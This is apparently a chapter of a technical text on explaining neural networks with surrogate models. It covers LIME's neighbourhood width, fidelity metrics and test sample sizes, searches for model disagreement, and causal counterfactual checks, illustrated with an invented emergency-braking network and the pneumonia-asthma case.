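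These coefficients have the same ratio as in the network's rule, where one metre per second counts as much as two metres. At the original state the surrogate's output is 0.75, so it also predicts braking. But at 20 metres per second its threshold for braking is 45 metres, while the network's is 40, so its coefficients explain the decision better than its counterfactual does.

Molnar's chapter *LIME* uses the method to explain a spam filter's output for the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)". The filter gave a spam probability of 0.99 to altered copies that kept the word "channel" and 0.17 to those without it, so LIME put all the weight on that word. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain why an image network had mistaken an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and it highlighted the fretboard.

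Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on models with known answers. They built classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten features for any review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. This shows that LIME can identify the right features of simple models, but not how well it works on a neural network, where the right answer is unknown. They also describe two limits. If the network is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear formula will match it. And if the network labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", greying out patches cannot reveal this because the tone covers the whole image.

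For tables of numbers, the standard LIME code first divides each feature's range into bins, four by default, and the surrogate receives only whether a copy falls in the same bin as the original. A coefficient therefore applies to a bin, such as "gap between 30 and 45 metres", rather than to the gap itself. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, proved that with enough samples, this version ignores features that the model ignores, and that when the model is linear, its coefficients are proportional to the model's own.

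But Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that any two inputs in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Suppose the bins for our network are 30 to 45 metres and 15 to 25 metres per second. The network brakes at 32 metres and 22 metres per second, where the time gap is 1.45 seconds, but not at 44 metres and 16 metres per second, where it is 2.75 seconds. LIME gives both states the same surrogate with the same output, so the surrogate must disagree with the network on one of them and fail the first check there. They suggest using more bins, or none, when exact values matter, as they clearly do for emergency braking.

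### The width of the neighbourhood

Changing the width can reverse an explanation. *OptiLIME* (2020) illustrates the effect of width with the function $x \sin x + 10$. Suppose we draw a line through two points on this curve, equally far to the left and right of $x = 1.57$ (a quarter of a full turn, in radians). The line fits both points exactly, and its slope is the cosine of their horizontal distance from $x = 1.57$. Points 0.1 away give a slope of 0.995, so the feature seems to raise the output. Points 1.57 away give a slope of zero. Points 3.14 away give a slope of −1, so the feature seems to lower the output.

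The problem with a very narrow neighbourhood is that all the coefficients can become zero. If we alter the braking state by only 2 metres and 1 metre per second, the network brakes in all four copies and both coefficients are zero. Gaudel and colleagues (2022), in *s-LIME*, found the same result on a real classifier when they reduced LIME's width from 0.75 to 0.1. One likely reason is that LIME draws its copies from the whole range of the data, so at a small width hardly any have much weight, and the code's built-in penalty on large coefficients pushes them to zero.

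The default width in the standard Python code is very large, at 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. With this width, the code still gives 41% of the full weight to a copy that shares no bin with the original, however many features there are. Garreau and von Luxburg nevertheless favour large widths, because they saw coefficients vanish at small widths and change sign at intermediate ones. At very large widths, each coefficient settles to the model's average output when the feature is in the original's bin minus its average output when the feature is in another bin. This difference is stable, but it describes the feature's effect across the whole dataset rather than on the one output the user asked about. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* also concludes that the default is not truly local.

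*Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) notes that no widely accepted criterion exists for choosing the width on real data. Molnar advises trying several widths and seeing whether the explanations make sense. Choosing a width this way is risky because a network can behave in ways that make no sense, so a user who rejects odd explanations may reject the accurate one. It is better to use several widths to check whether a coefficient keeps the same sign. If the sign changes, the explanation should state the range of widths over which it holds.

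### Local surrogates that are not linear

A bent line might fit the neighbourhood where no straight line does. In 2025, *Beyond Linear Surrogates* proposed a method that fits bent lines, called HF-LIME, which changes both the sampling and the surrogate. It makes each copy by moving a random distance from the input in a random direction, keeping every copy inside a ball around the input. Its surrogate is a sum of hinges. A hinge is a feature's effect that stays at zero on one side of some value and changes in a straight line on the other. The method can also multiply hinges together to represent interactions.

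Shrestha, Dubey and Liu compared HF-LIME with LIME and with LEMON, an earlier method that samples from a ball but keeps a linear surrogate. They used five datasets, three types of model and six widths, and measured the root mean square error between surrogate and model on 50,000 new points around each input. On average, HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON's error was itself 47% lower than LIME's, so most of the improvement over LIME came from better sampling and not from the nonlinear surrogate. The comparison also favours HF-LIME and LEMON because the test points came from the same ball-shaped distribution that both methods use for fitting.

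The table gives the errors for the one neural network among the three models, at LIME's default width. The network's output is a probability.

| Dataset | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| Diabetes | 0.242 | 0.145 | 0.139 |
| Breast cancer | 0.985 | 0.228 | 0.287 |
| Credit | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.308 |
| Liver disease | 0.471 | 0.297 | 0.269 |

LIME's error was above 0.5 on the breast cancer and credit datasets. That is worse than no explanation, since a surrogate that always answered 0.5 could not have an error above 0.5. HF-LIME did much better, but the linear LEMON beat it on breast cancer, and an error of 0.3 can still turn a probability of 0.7 into 0.4. At the narrowest width, 0.1, HF-LIME's error on the network was 0.085 or less for every dataset. HF-LIME can therefore approximate the network closely in a small neighbourhood but only roughly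 in a large one.

Hinges are also harder to read than a single coefficient. HF-LIME scores each hinge by its coefficient and adds up the scores that involve the same feature. Suppose one hinge is zero until the closing speed reaches 15 metres per second and then rises by 0.1 for each extra metre per second. For a car closing at 10 metres per second, this hinge adds nothing to the output, yet it adds 0.1 to the score for speed. An engineer should report each hinge's value at the input alongside its coefficient.

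Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) use a tree as the local surrogate in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*. Their method grows an ordinary tree on the samples around the input and converts it into a small network with one unit for each test and one for each leaf. It then softens the tests, as in Frosst and Hinton's tree, and adjusts all the thresholds together to reduce the weighted error. They report consistently higher fidelity than LIME's usual surrogates on several tabular datasets, though the method takes more computation. Because the tests are soft, leaves off the path also contribute to the output, so their claim that the user can still read a rule from the path is only partly true.

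### A method for systems with deadlines

LIME can be slow because it queries the network for every altered copy of the input. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about 10 minutes to explain one output of a large image network. In *Hardware Acceleration of Explainable Machine Learning using Tensor Processing Units* (2021), Pan and Mishra sought explanations fast enough for safety-critical systems, where a late answer can be catastrophic. They extended the work in *Hardware Acceleration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

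Their surrogate is a single convolution, an operation that slides one small set of weights, the kernel, across the input and takes a weighted sum at each position. If $X$ is the input, $Y$ the network's output and $K$ the kernel, the surrogate has to satisfy

$$X * K = Y$$

The Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, turns convolution into ordinary multiplication, one wave at a time. The kernel therefore comes from a division:

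$$K = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\mathcal{F}(Y)}{\mathcal{F}(X)}\right)$$

To score a feature, the method sets it to zero, applies the kernel to the altered input and subtracts the result from $Y$. The procedure consists of matrix operations with no repeated search, so it suits a tensor processing unit (TPU), a Google chip built to multiply matrices. The TPU can process the rows of an image in parallel on different cores, then do the same for the columns.

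Pan and Mishra timed the method on the networks VGG19, which classified small photographs, and ResNet50, which detected malware from traces of processor activity. The table shows the average time in seconds to explain ten input-output pairs.

| Hardware | VGG19 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor (CPU) | 550.7 | 1456.1 |
| Graphics chip, 2021 paper | 168 | 502 |
| Newer graphics chip, 2023 paper | 29 | 176 |
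| TPU | 15.2 | 36.8 |

The TPU was 36 times as fast as the CPU on VGG19 and about 40 times as fast on ResNet50. Ten pairs still took 15.2 seconds, or about 1.5 seconds each, and a car closing at 20 metres per second covers 30 metres in that time. That is fast enough for an analyst studying an attack, but too slow for a driver to act on. Integrated gradients was faster than distillation on the TPU, taking 4.5 seconds on VGG19 and 0.8 on ResNet50. This method adds up the network's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a blank input to the real one.

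Pan and Mishra did not measure the surrogate's fidelity in either paper. They reported the networks' classification accuracy, the running times, a few worked examples and, in the later paper, the power used. In one example, the method picked out a cat's face and ear. In another, they write that it gave by far the highest weight to the second step of a malware trace, when the program stored its type of attack. But the weights printed beside that example in 2021 are 0.215 for the second step and 0.779 for the fourth, so the example is weak evidence that the method finds the right feature.

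They argue that a convolution suits networks made mostly of convolutional layers. But those networks apply non-linear steps between layers, and a single convolution has none.

### A case with two numbers

A very small example shows what can go wrong when the method fits a single pair. Let the input be $X = (3, 1)$ and the network's output $Y = (1, 0)$. With only two positions, the convolution is circular, so the kernel wraps around from the end to the beginning:

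$$y_0 = x_0k_0 + x_1k_1, \qquad y_1 = x_0k_1 + x_1k_0$$

The Fourier transform of two numbers is their sum and their difference, which gives $(4, 2)$ for $X$ and $(1, 1)$ for $Y$. Dividing the transform of $Y$ by that of $X$ gives $(1/4, 1/2)$. To transform back, we take half the sum and half the difference, so $K = (3/8, -1/8)$. The fit is exact, since $3 \times 3/8 - 1/8 = 1$ and $-3/8 + 3/8 = 0$.

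Each input's contribution to the surrogate's first output, which is 1, is the amount the output falls when that input is deleted. Without the first input, the output is −1/8, so the first input's contribution is $1 - (-1/8) = 9/8$. Without the second, the output is 9/8, so the second input's contribution is $1 - 9/8 = -1/8$. According to this explanation, the first input produced the output and the second slightly reduced it.

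This pair could have come from a network that computes $(x_0/3,\ 0)$, using only the first input, or from one that computes $(x_1,\ 0)$, using only the second. Both networks turn $(3, 1)$ into $(1, 0)$, so the method gives them the same kernel and the same explanation. That explanation is roughly right for the first network but badly wrong for the second, because it credits the input that the second network ignores and gives a negative score to the only one it uses.

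The surrogate passes the first check perfectly in both cases, but only because the method solved for a kernel that would pass. An exact fit to one pair exists whenever no wave in the input has zero strength, whatever the network computes, so agreement at that pair is no evidence for the explanation. (When a wave does have zero strength, as with the input $(1, 1)$, whose difference is zero, the division fails.)

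Setting the second input to zero in the networks themselves, not just in the surrogate, shows that the two networks differ. Given $(3, 0)$, the first network still outputs $(1, 0)$, the second outputs $(0, 0)$, and the surrogate outputs $(9/8, -3/8)$, which matches neither.

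## Measuring how well the surrogate matches the network

A surrogate can match the network exactly on one input and still misrepresent how the network works, so engineers measure fidelity over many inputs. They run both models on inputs that were not used to fit the surrogate and compare the outputs. This does not require knowing the correct outputs, so fidelity is much easier to measure than accuracy. However, the result depends on the measure the engineers choose and, even more, on the inputs.

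### Four measures

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of inputs on which both models make the same decision. It ignores probabilities, which the mean squared difference takes into account:

$$D_\mu(g,h)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\left[(g(x)-h(x))^2\right]$$

Here $g$ is the surrogate, $h$ is the network, $\mu$ is the evaluation distribution, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs drawn from $\mu$. Suppose the network gives four inputs probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and the surrogate gives them 0.6, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the models agree on all four decisions. The squared differences are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, so their average, $D$, is 0.03, and three-quarters of it comes from the first input.

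It is hard to tell whether 0.03 is good. If the network's outputs barely vary, a surrogate that always gives the same number can score just as well. A skill score therefore compares the surrogate with a reference guess $r$:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{D_\mu(g,h)}{D_\mu(r,h)}$$

A skill of 1 means an exact match, 0 means no better than the reference, and a negative value means worse than the reference. Always guessing 0.5 on the four inputs gives a mean squared difference of 0.125, so the surrogate's skill is 1 − 0.03/0.125 = 0.76. $R^2$ is the skill when the reference always guesses the network's average output on the evaluation inputs. That average is 0.5 here, so $R^2$ is also 0.76.

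Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, used $R^2$ to measure how well a linear surrogate can match a network. For a network that had learned the curve $x \sin x$ between −4 and 4, the score was −0.01, so the best straight line was no better than a constant. For a network that predicts medical insurance costs, it was 0.92. When tested against the actual costs, however, the surrogate had an $R^2$ of only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the costs. The 8% of the variance that the surrogate missed included the behaviour that made the network better than a linear model, which is probably the part that most needs explaining.

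### Overall fidelity is a weighted average

If we divide the inputs into regions $A_1,\dots,A_K$, the overall squared difference is the average of the regional ones, each weighted by the share of test inputs that fall in that region:

$$D_\mu(g,h)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu(A_k)\,D_{\mu(\cdot\mid A_k)}(g,h)$$

The same holds for the agreement rate. Suppose an engineer tests a surrogate of the hypothetical braking network on a driving log of 10,000 states. Of these, 200 are near-collision states, where the time gap is under 2 seconds, so the network brakes.

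| States | Share of log | Number | Agreement | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 9,800 | 99% | 98 |
| Near-collision | 2% | 200 | 60% | 80 |
| All | 100% | 10,000 | 98.2% | 178 |

The overall agreement of 98.2% is correct, but it mostly reflects ordinary driving. People are far more likely to ask why the car braked than why it didn't brake on an open road, and the surrogate can't explain 80 of the 200 braking decisions because it predicts no braking in those cases.

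A skill score would have revealed the problem. If we write "brake" as 1 and "don't brake" as 0, the mean squared difference between the surrogate and the network is the disagreement rate. A useless surrogate that never brakes disagrees with the network on 200 states, and the real surrogate disagrees on 178, so the real surrogate's skill relative to the useless one is only 1 − 178/200 = 0.11. A skill score doesn't show where the errors are, so the engineer also needs the rows of the table.

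Overall agreement depends on the mix of test states, which the engineer chooses. If the engineer tested the same surrogate on equal numbers of ordinary and near-collision states, overall agreement would be 79.5%.

### Errors near the explained input

A local surrogate has the same problem on a smaller scale, because most of the altered copies in a neighbourhood lie some distance from the input at its centre. Christopher Burger measured the effect in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, using a small neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. Burger chose 50 inputs for which the network gave the two classes nearly equal probabilities, between 0.49 and 0.51. For each input, Burger fitted a logistic surrogate (a linear formula whose result is converted to a value between 0 and 1) to 3,000 altered copies and tested it on 4,500 new ones. The skill scores compare the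 surrogate with a constant guess, which was the network's average output on the copies used for fitting.

| Distance from the explained input | Share of test copies | Mean squared difference | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

Near the explained input, the squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities was 0.1094, twice the overall figure, and the skill was about a third of its overall value. That squared difference corresponds to a typical gap of 0.33 in probability. At the explained inputs themselves, the average gap was 0.19, enough to turn a borderline case into a fairly clear one. Fitting the surrogate to soft targets instead of hard labels only changed the squared difference near the input to 0.1093.

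The experiment tested the surrogate under difficult conditions. All 50 inputs lay on the decision boundary, and the noise used to produce the copies had a standard deviation of 1, as large as the radius of the crescents, so each "neighbourhood" covered much of the dataset. Narrower neighbourhoods would probably have shown a smaller contrast. But borderline decisions are often the ones people dispute, and wide neighbourhoods are common in practice.

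Burger's next experiment examined the copies themselves, using US census records with five numerical features: age, education, weekly working hours, capital gains and capital losses. Adding random noise made 72.9% of the copies physically impossible, usually because a gain or loss had become negative. Most people have no gains or losses, and noise pushes a zero below zero half the time, so at least one of the two goes negative in 75% of their copies. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better, at 73.2%. Drawing whole records from the 150 nearest real people produced no impossible copies.

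The 73% figure depends heavily on those two features. When Burger ran LIME's own sampling on six census features that did not include them, only 0.2% of copies were impossible, although 5.3% had values outside the range of the training data. Preserving correlations does reduce the share of copies that are possible but very unusual. In breast-cancer data, the radius and perimeter of a cell nucleus are almost perfectly correlated. A test that flags about a tenth of real cases as unusual flagged 66.4% of copies made with independent noise and 11.7% of those made with correlated noise.

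When copies describe people who can't exist, the surrogate uses up some of its limited complexity matching the network's outputs for them, and a fidelity score computed on similar copies is higher as a result. An engineer may have good reason to test strange inputs, for example to see how robust a network is, but should then report the result as a robustness test.

The last experiment tested whether fidelity can show which explanation to believe. The target was a random forest, and the surrogates were LIME's linear formulas, fitted to copies from several sampling methods and tested on the 50 nearest real records. Four of the methods resampled or shuffled the features of nearby records, and all had nearly the same squared difference as the reference method, between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Yet shuffling changed which feature had the largest coefficient in 16% to 20% of cases, compared with 8% when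 Burger only drew a new sample. With LIME's own sampling, the top feature changed in 90% of cases and the squared difference rose to 0.0172. That sampling differs from the others in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. But the shuffled versions show that two surrogates can match a model equally well and still rank its features differently, so a high fidelity score is not enough to show which ranking to believe.

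### Students that could match but don't

Low fidelity can result from the fitting process even when the surrogate is complex enough to match the network. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) gave the student the same architecture as its teacher, so that a perfect copy was possible. With a small network for handwritten digits, the student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images once it had enough examples. With ResNet-56, a deeper network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes, agreement on test images stayed below 80%, even with 50,000 synthetic images added to the fitting data. On the fitting data, agreement was only 95%.

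To find out why, Stanton and colleagues turned to a smaller network of the same kind. The student agreed with its teacher on 79% of its training inputs after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Some set of weights would have made the student match its teacher perfectly, but ordinary training did not find it. They then mixed the teacher's finished weights into the student's random starting weights. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, training settled on a different and worse solution. At 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%.

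Agreement can also be high for reasons unrelated to distillation. A model that is right 95% of the time and one that is right 75% of the time must agree on at least 70% of cases, even if neither learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues controlled for this by training another student in the same way on an unrelated teacher. That student often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as the teacher's own student did. The equivalent check for a readable surrogate is to fit a tree of the same size to the true labels and measure how often it agrees with the network. If the distilled tree hardly agrees more often, its fidelity is mostly due to the tree and the network having learned the same task.

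These students were networks, and a decision tree of 15 nodes is more likely to be too small to match its teacher, but the diagnosis is still useful. If a surrogate matches the network poorly even on the inputs used to fit it, either it is too small or the fitting procedure failed to find a better one, and more data of the same sort won't help. If it matches well on those inputs but poorly on fresh ones, the engineer should look for more or better-chosen inputs.

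Stanton and colleagues also reported that the students with the highest fidelity were not always the most accurate, and two studies from 2025 revisited this. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) varied how much of the teacher's data the students received. On the 100-class photographs, a student with a tenth of the data got 35% right when it learned from labels and 61% when it learned from the teacher. With all the data, distillation added only 2 percentage points. Across dataset sizes, agreement with the teacher rose more when distillation improved accuracy more, but it never reached 100%.

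Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found no such pattern in language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On most of their reasoning tasks, a student's accuracy had no significant correlation with its agreement with the teacher, and on one set of arithmetic problems the correlation was −0.63. More accurate students also did not write out reasoning more like the teacher's. The results are compatible because Lanzillotta and colleagues varied the amount of data for students identical to their teachers, while Ramesh and colleagues compared models of different sizes. Either way, engineers cannot use a surrogate's accuracy to measure its fidelity.

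### How many test cases are enough

Suppose the surrogate agrees with the network on every test case. It may still disagree on cases that nobody tested. If the true disagreement rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent cases show no disagreement is $(1-p)^n$. With 95% confidence we can rule out any rate for which this chance is below 5%, so the highest rate still standing is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{which is}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

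If the surrogate disagrees with the network in 1% of cases, the chance that 299 cases all agree is just under 5%, so 299 cases without a disagreement support a rate under 1%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29 cases for a rate under 10%, 299 for under 1% and 2,995 for under 0.1%. When there are no disagreements, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. With one disagreement, supporting a rate under 1% takes 473 cases instead of 299.

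The bound applies only to the distribution the cases were drawn from. Of 299 states drawn at random from the braking log, about six would be near-collisions. Even if the surrogate matched the network on all six, the engineer could conclude only that the disagreement rate in near-collisions is under 39%, which is too loose to be of much use for emergency braking. To collect 299 near-collision states at random, the engineer would have to draw about 15,000 from the log. Sampling near-collisions separately is much easier, as long as the samples resemble real ones.

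An engineer who wants to make claims about several regions also needs more cases in each. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) suggests dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among the claims. With five regions, each claim gets 1%, and showing that a region's disagreement rate is under 1% takes 459 cases with no disagreements instead of 299.

The cases must also be independent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* warns that treating several invoices from one supplier's template as separate trials can badly understate the uncertainty. The problem is worse with driving data. A camera recording 30 frames per second produces 2,995 frames in about 100 seconds, but they may show only one car following another. It would be better to count separate encounters than frames.

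Repeated testing weakens the evidence too. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers developers who have already tuned a system to pass the test. If an engineer adjusts a tree until the disagreements on a test set disappear, that set has become fitting data, and the calculation needs new cases. Checking a new case takes less effort here than in most safety testing, because it only requires querying both models. Finding thousands of realistic and independent inputs is usually harder.

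### Finding where the models disagree

An engineer who knows the system can identify regions such as "near-collision", but others have to be found by searching. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple method, DeltaXplainer. It labels each input 1 if two models disagree on it and 0 if they agree, fits a decision tree to those labels, and keeps the rules that predict disagreement.

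For example, the braking tree that splits once, at a gap of 20 metres, never brakes beyond that distance, whatever the speed. A good search would return the rule "gap between 20 and 40 metres and closing speed above 20 metres per second". Every state in that region has a time gap under 2 seconds, so the network always brakes there, even though the tree does not. An engineer can read the rule, see the danger and decide whether to add a split or a new feature.

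Rida and colleagues designed the method to compare a model with its own retrained version, and tested it on random forests. On electricity price data, it worked well after an abrupt change in the inputs, when three or four rules covered 81% of the disagreements. After a subtle change, it found at most 40% of them, even with dozens of rules. The disagreement tree still classified 93% to 95% of inputs correctly in most of those runs, because the two models agreed on nearly all inputs and predicting "agree" was usually correct. When Rida and colleagues required each rule to cover at least 10% of the data, the method returned no rules, even though the models still disagreed on some inputs. An empty result can therefore mean that the regions of disagreement are too small or too scattered for the search to find.

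The direction of a disagreement also matters. Deé-Lukács, Földvári and Pataricza, in *Evaluation of Embedded AI Through Model Difference Analysis*, compared a neural network with a decision tree that both used sensor readings from a metro train's air compressor to signal whether it was faulty. The tree learned from the true labels, so it was not a distilled surrogate, but the counts still show the direction of the disagreements, which an overall rate leaves out.

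| | Tree signals a fault | Tree signals no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Network signals a fault | 7,234 | 48 |
| Network signals no fault | 3,826 | 292,282 |

The tree and the network agree on 98.7% of readings. Among readings where at least one signals a fault, they disagree on 35%, but nearly all of these disagreements are false alarms by the tree, which Deé-Lukács and colleagues deliberately made oversensitive. When the network signals a fault, the tree does too in 99.3% of cases, so it would almost always provide a rule to explain the alarm. When only the tree signals a fault, it cannot explain why the network did not.

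Deé-Lukács and colleagues then locate regions of disagreement, identify the kinds of error in each, rank the regions by how much harm those errors could do in the wider system, and decide on a repair. On this ranking, the 90 real faults that the tree caught and the network missed deserve attention before the thousands of false alarms. One rule they extracted for cases where the tree was right and the network wrong combined low pressure readings with an oil temperature between about 67 and 70 degrees, which gives a maintenance engineer something specific to examine.

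A search can prove that two models disagree somewhere, but a search that finds no disagreement doesn't support a bound like the one from 299 clean cases, because the inputs it tests are not a random sample. The engineer needs a search to find regions worth repairing and a fresh random sample from each important region to measure the disagreement that remains after the repair.

### When the inputs change

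A surrogate that matched the network during testing may meet different inputs later. If the mix of situations changes but agreement within each region stays the same, the regional figures are enough to recalculate overall agreement. Suppose the invented braking network is used in a city where near-collisions make up 10% of states instead of 2%. Overall agreement would fall from 98.2% to 95.1%.

Agreement is harder to estimate for new kinds of input, because it can change within a region too. Eshbaugh fitted a network and its linear surrogate to California house prices, using only the middle 80% of incomes, then tested both on the extremes. The surrogate's $R^2$ with the network was about 0.65 in the middle group and 0.289 in the lowest-income tenth. Eshbaugh attributes the fall to the network behaving less linearly there. It may also be partly due to a smaller spread in the network's outputs,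 which lowers $R^2$ even if the errors stay the same size, so it helps to report the squared difference as well.

In the highest-income tenth, the surrogate's fidelity to the network was again about $R^2 = 0.65$, but the network's typical error in predicting prices had risen from 0.52 to 0.93, and the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did. Measuring fidelity alone would not have revealed that the network was failing.

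In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) recommends choosing the difficult conditions before release, measuring the student against the teacher on each, and publishing the losses and the reasons for accepting them. Wang cites tests of distilled models for computer code, in which researchers rewrote programs without changing what they do and found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that accuracy tests had missed. For a braking surrogate, similar tests might vary road surface, sensor noise or the type of vehicle ahead, if the network receives those inputs.

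After release, an engineer can keep measuring fidelity by running both models on live inputs and recording every disagreement. Unlike monitoring accuracy, this does not require waiting to learn whether the network was right. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the safety of machine-learning components, offers a way to organise these records. It divides a system's possible operating conditions into situations and updates a separate estimate for each as evidence arrives, with more uncertainty where observations are few. If it were applied to fidelity, the system could keep showing the surrogate's explanations in well-tested situations and withhold them in a new one, such as the first snowfall, until enough comparisons have accumulated.

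## Testing whether the explanation names real causes

People usually read a surrogate's explanation as a claim about causes, whatever the surrogate's fidelity. "The car braked because the gap was short" implies that the car would not have braked if the gap had been longer. An engineer can check this by lengthening the gap in the input and running the network again. This test can identify a cause of the network's output, which may differ from the causes of a crash, a loan default or a death.

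### A model that learned that asthma lowers risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate models, scoring 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. A less accurate program learned readable rules, one of which gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying.

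The rule described a real pattern. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The researchers concluded that the networks must have learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but not what other dangerous patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

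Some invented figures show how the pattern arises.

| | Deaths in intensive care | Deaths in ordinary care | Share in intensive care | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 5% | 20% | 90% | 6.5% |
| No asthma | 4% | 12% | 10% | 11.2% |

Asthma makes death more likely under either kind of care, yet asthma patients die less often overall because most of them get intensive care. A network that receives the patient's history but not the type of care will learn the overall death rates. If a hospital sent asthma patients home because the network gave them low risk scores, they would face the 20% risk.

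As with the misdiagnosed diabetic patients earlier, a faithful surrogate has to reproduce the network's mistake and show asthma lowering the score. An engineer can test the explanation by changing a patient's asthma entry from "yes" to "no" and rerunning the network. Testing what asthma does to patients is much harder because it could mean changing their care, which Caruana and colleagues note is usually unethical.

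Comparing several kinds of model will not expose the mistake either. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) analysed pneumonia records from 1989. After they adjusted for the other recorded risk factors, a history of asthma was still associated with 20% lower odds of death, and a history of chest pain with more than 30% lower odds, in every class of model they used. Better data can help. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that retraining the model with a missing feature closely correlated with asthma would probably make asthma raise the predicted risk. In the invented figures, the type of care is such a feature.

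### Equal outputs with different causes

At a gap of 10 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the time gap is 1 second, so the invented braking network brakes. The earlier tree, which splits once at a gap of 20 metres, also brakes. If we cut the closing speed to 4 metres per second, the time gap becomes 2.5 seconds and the network releases the brake. The tree keeps braking because it ignores speed.

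More test data might not reveal this if the closing speed never varies. At 10 metres per second, the network brakes below exactly 20 metres, so the tree has 100% fidelity on a test log in which every car is closing at that speed.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes the same problem in language models that write out their reasoning before an answer. In one causal model, the reasoning produces the answer. In another, the input produces the answer directly and the reasoning is only a justification. Some version of the second model can exactly reproduce any data the first generates. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) accepts this limit. It requires a surrogate to reproduce every observation so far, but does not claim that the surrogate contains the rules that govern the black box. That standard is reasonable for summarising past behaviour, but too weak for an explanation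 that people will use to predict the effects of a change.

Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, criticise surrogates for capturing correlation between inputs and outputs instead of causation. This is fair for a surrogate fitted only to recorded cases, but too sweeping for methods such as LIME and TREPAN, which alter inputs and rerun the network to see how its output changes. The criticism is stronger for claims about the world outside the network, where changing one variable often changes others too.

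### Interventions, counterfactuals and structural causal models

An intervention, written $do(X=x)$, sets a variable $X$ to a chosen value $x$, regardless of what would normally determine it. This differs from observing that $X$ has the value $x$. In the invented hospital, most patients we observe in ordinary care have no asthma. If we moved everyone to ordinary care, the group would include all the asthma patients, and more of them would die.

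A structural causal model makes it possible to calculate the results of interventions. It gives each variable an equation:

$$x_k = f_k(\mathrm{PA}_k, u_k)$$

$\mathrm{PA}_k$ stands for the variable's direct causes, or parents, and $u_k$ is a background term for everything the model leaves out. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to its effect. To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with a constant and recalculate everything downstream.

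For the braking example, suppose the radar detected the vehicle ahead two seconds ago, at a distance of about 28 metres, and the closing speed has been constant since. If $G$ is the gap now and $S$ is the closing speed, then

$$G = 28 - 2S + u$$

where $u$ is the difference between the real starting distance and 28 metres. The car is now 10 metres behind, closing at 10 metres per second and braking. Would it have braked if it had been closing at 6 metres per second? This is a counterfactual question, because it concerns a single case whose actual outcome we know. Answering it takes three steps:

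1. **Abduction:** infer the background terms from what happened. The equation gives 10 = 28 − 20 + $u$, so $u$ is 2.
2. **Action:** make the change, replacing whatever determined the speed with $S = 6$.
3. **Prediction:** recalculate. The gap is 28 − 12 + 2 = 18 metres and the time gap is 3 seconds, so the network does not brake.

If we had changed only the speed and left the gap at 10 metres, the time gap would have been 1.67 seconds and the network would have braked. Both calculations are correct. Holding the gap fixed measures the direct effect of speed on the output, and letting the gap respond measures the total effect. An engineer debugging the network usually wants the direct effect, while an investigator asking whether a slower approach would have avoided the braking wants the total effect. The surrogate that brakes when the gap is below 20 metres brakes in both cases, so it gets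 the total effect wrong.

The same distinction applies to the hospital figures, where asthma has a harmful direct effect when care is held fixed but a protective total effect because it leads to intensive care.

Interventional questions, unlike counterfactual ones, usually concern a population. Galhotra and colleagues give the example of lending. "How many applicants would get a loan if everyone chose to repay over 24 months?" is an interventional question. "How many of the people we refused would have got one if they had chosen 24 months?" is counterfactual. Past records can answer the interventional question if we know which background variables $C$ to adjust for, which are gender and age in this example:

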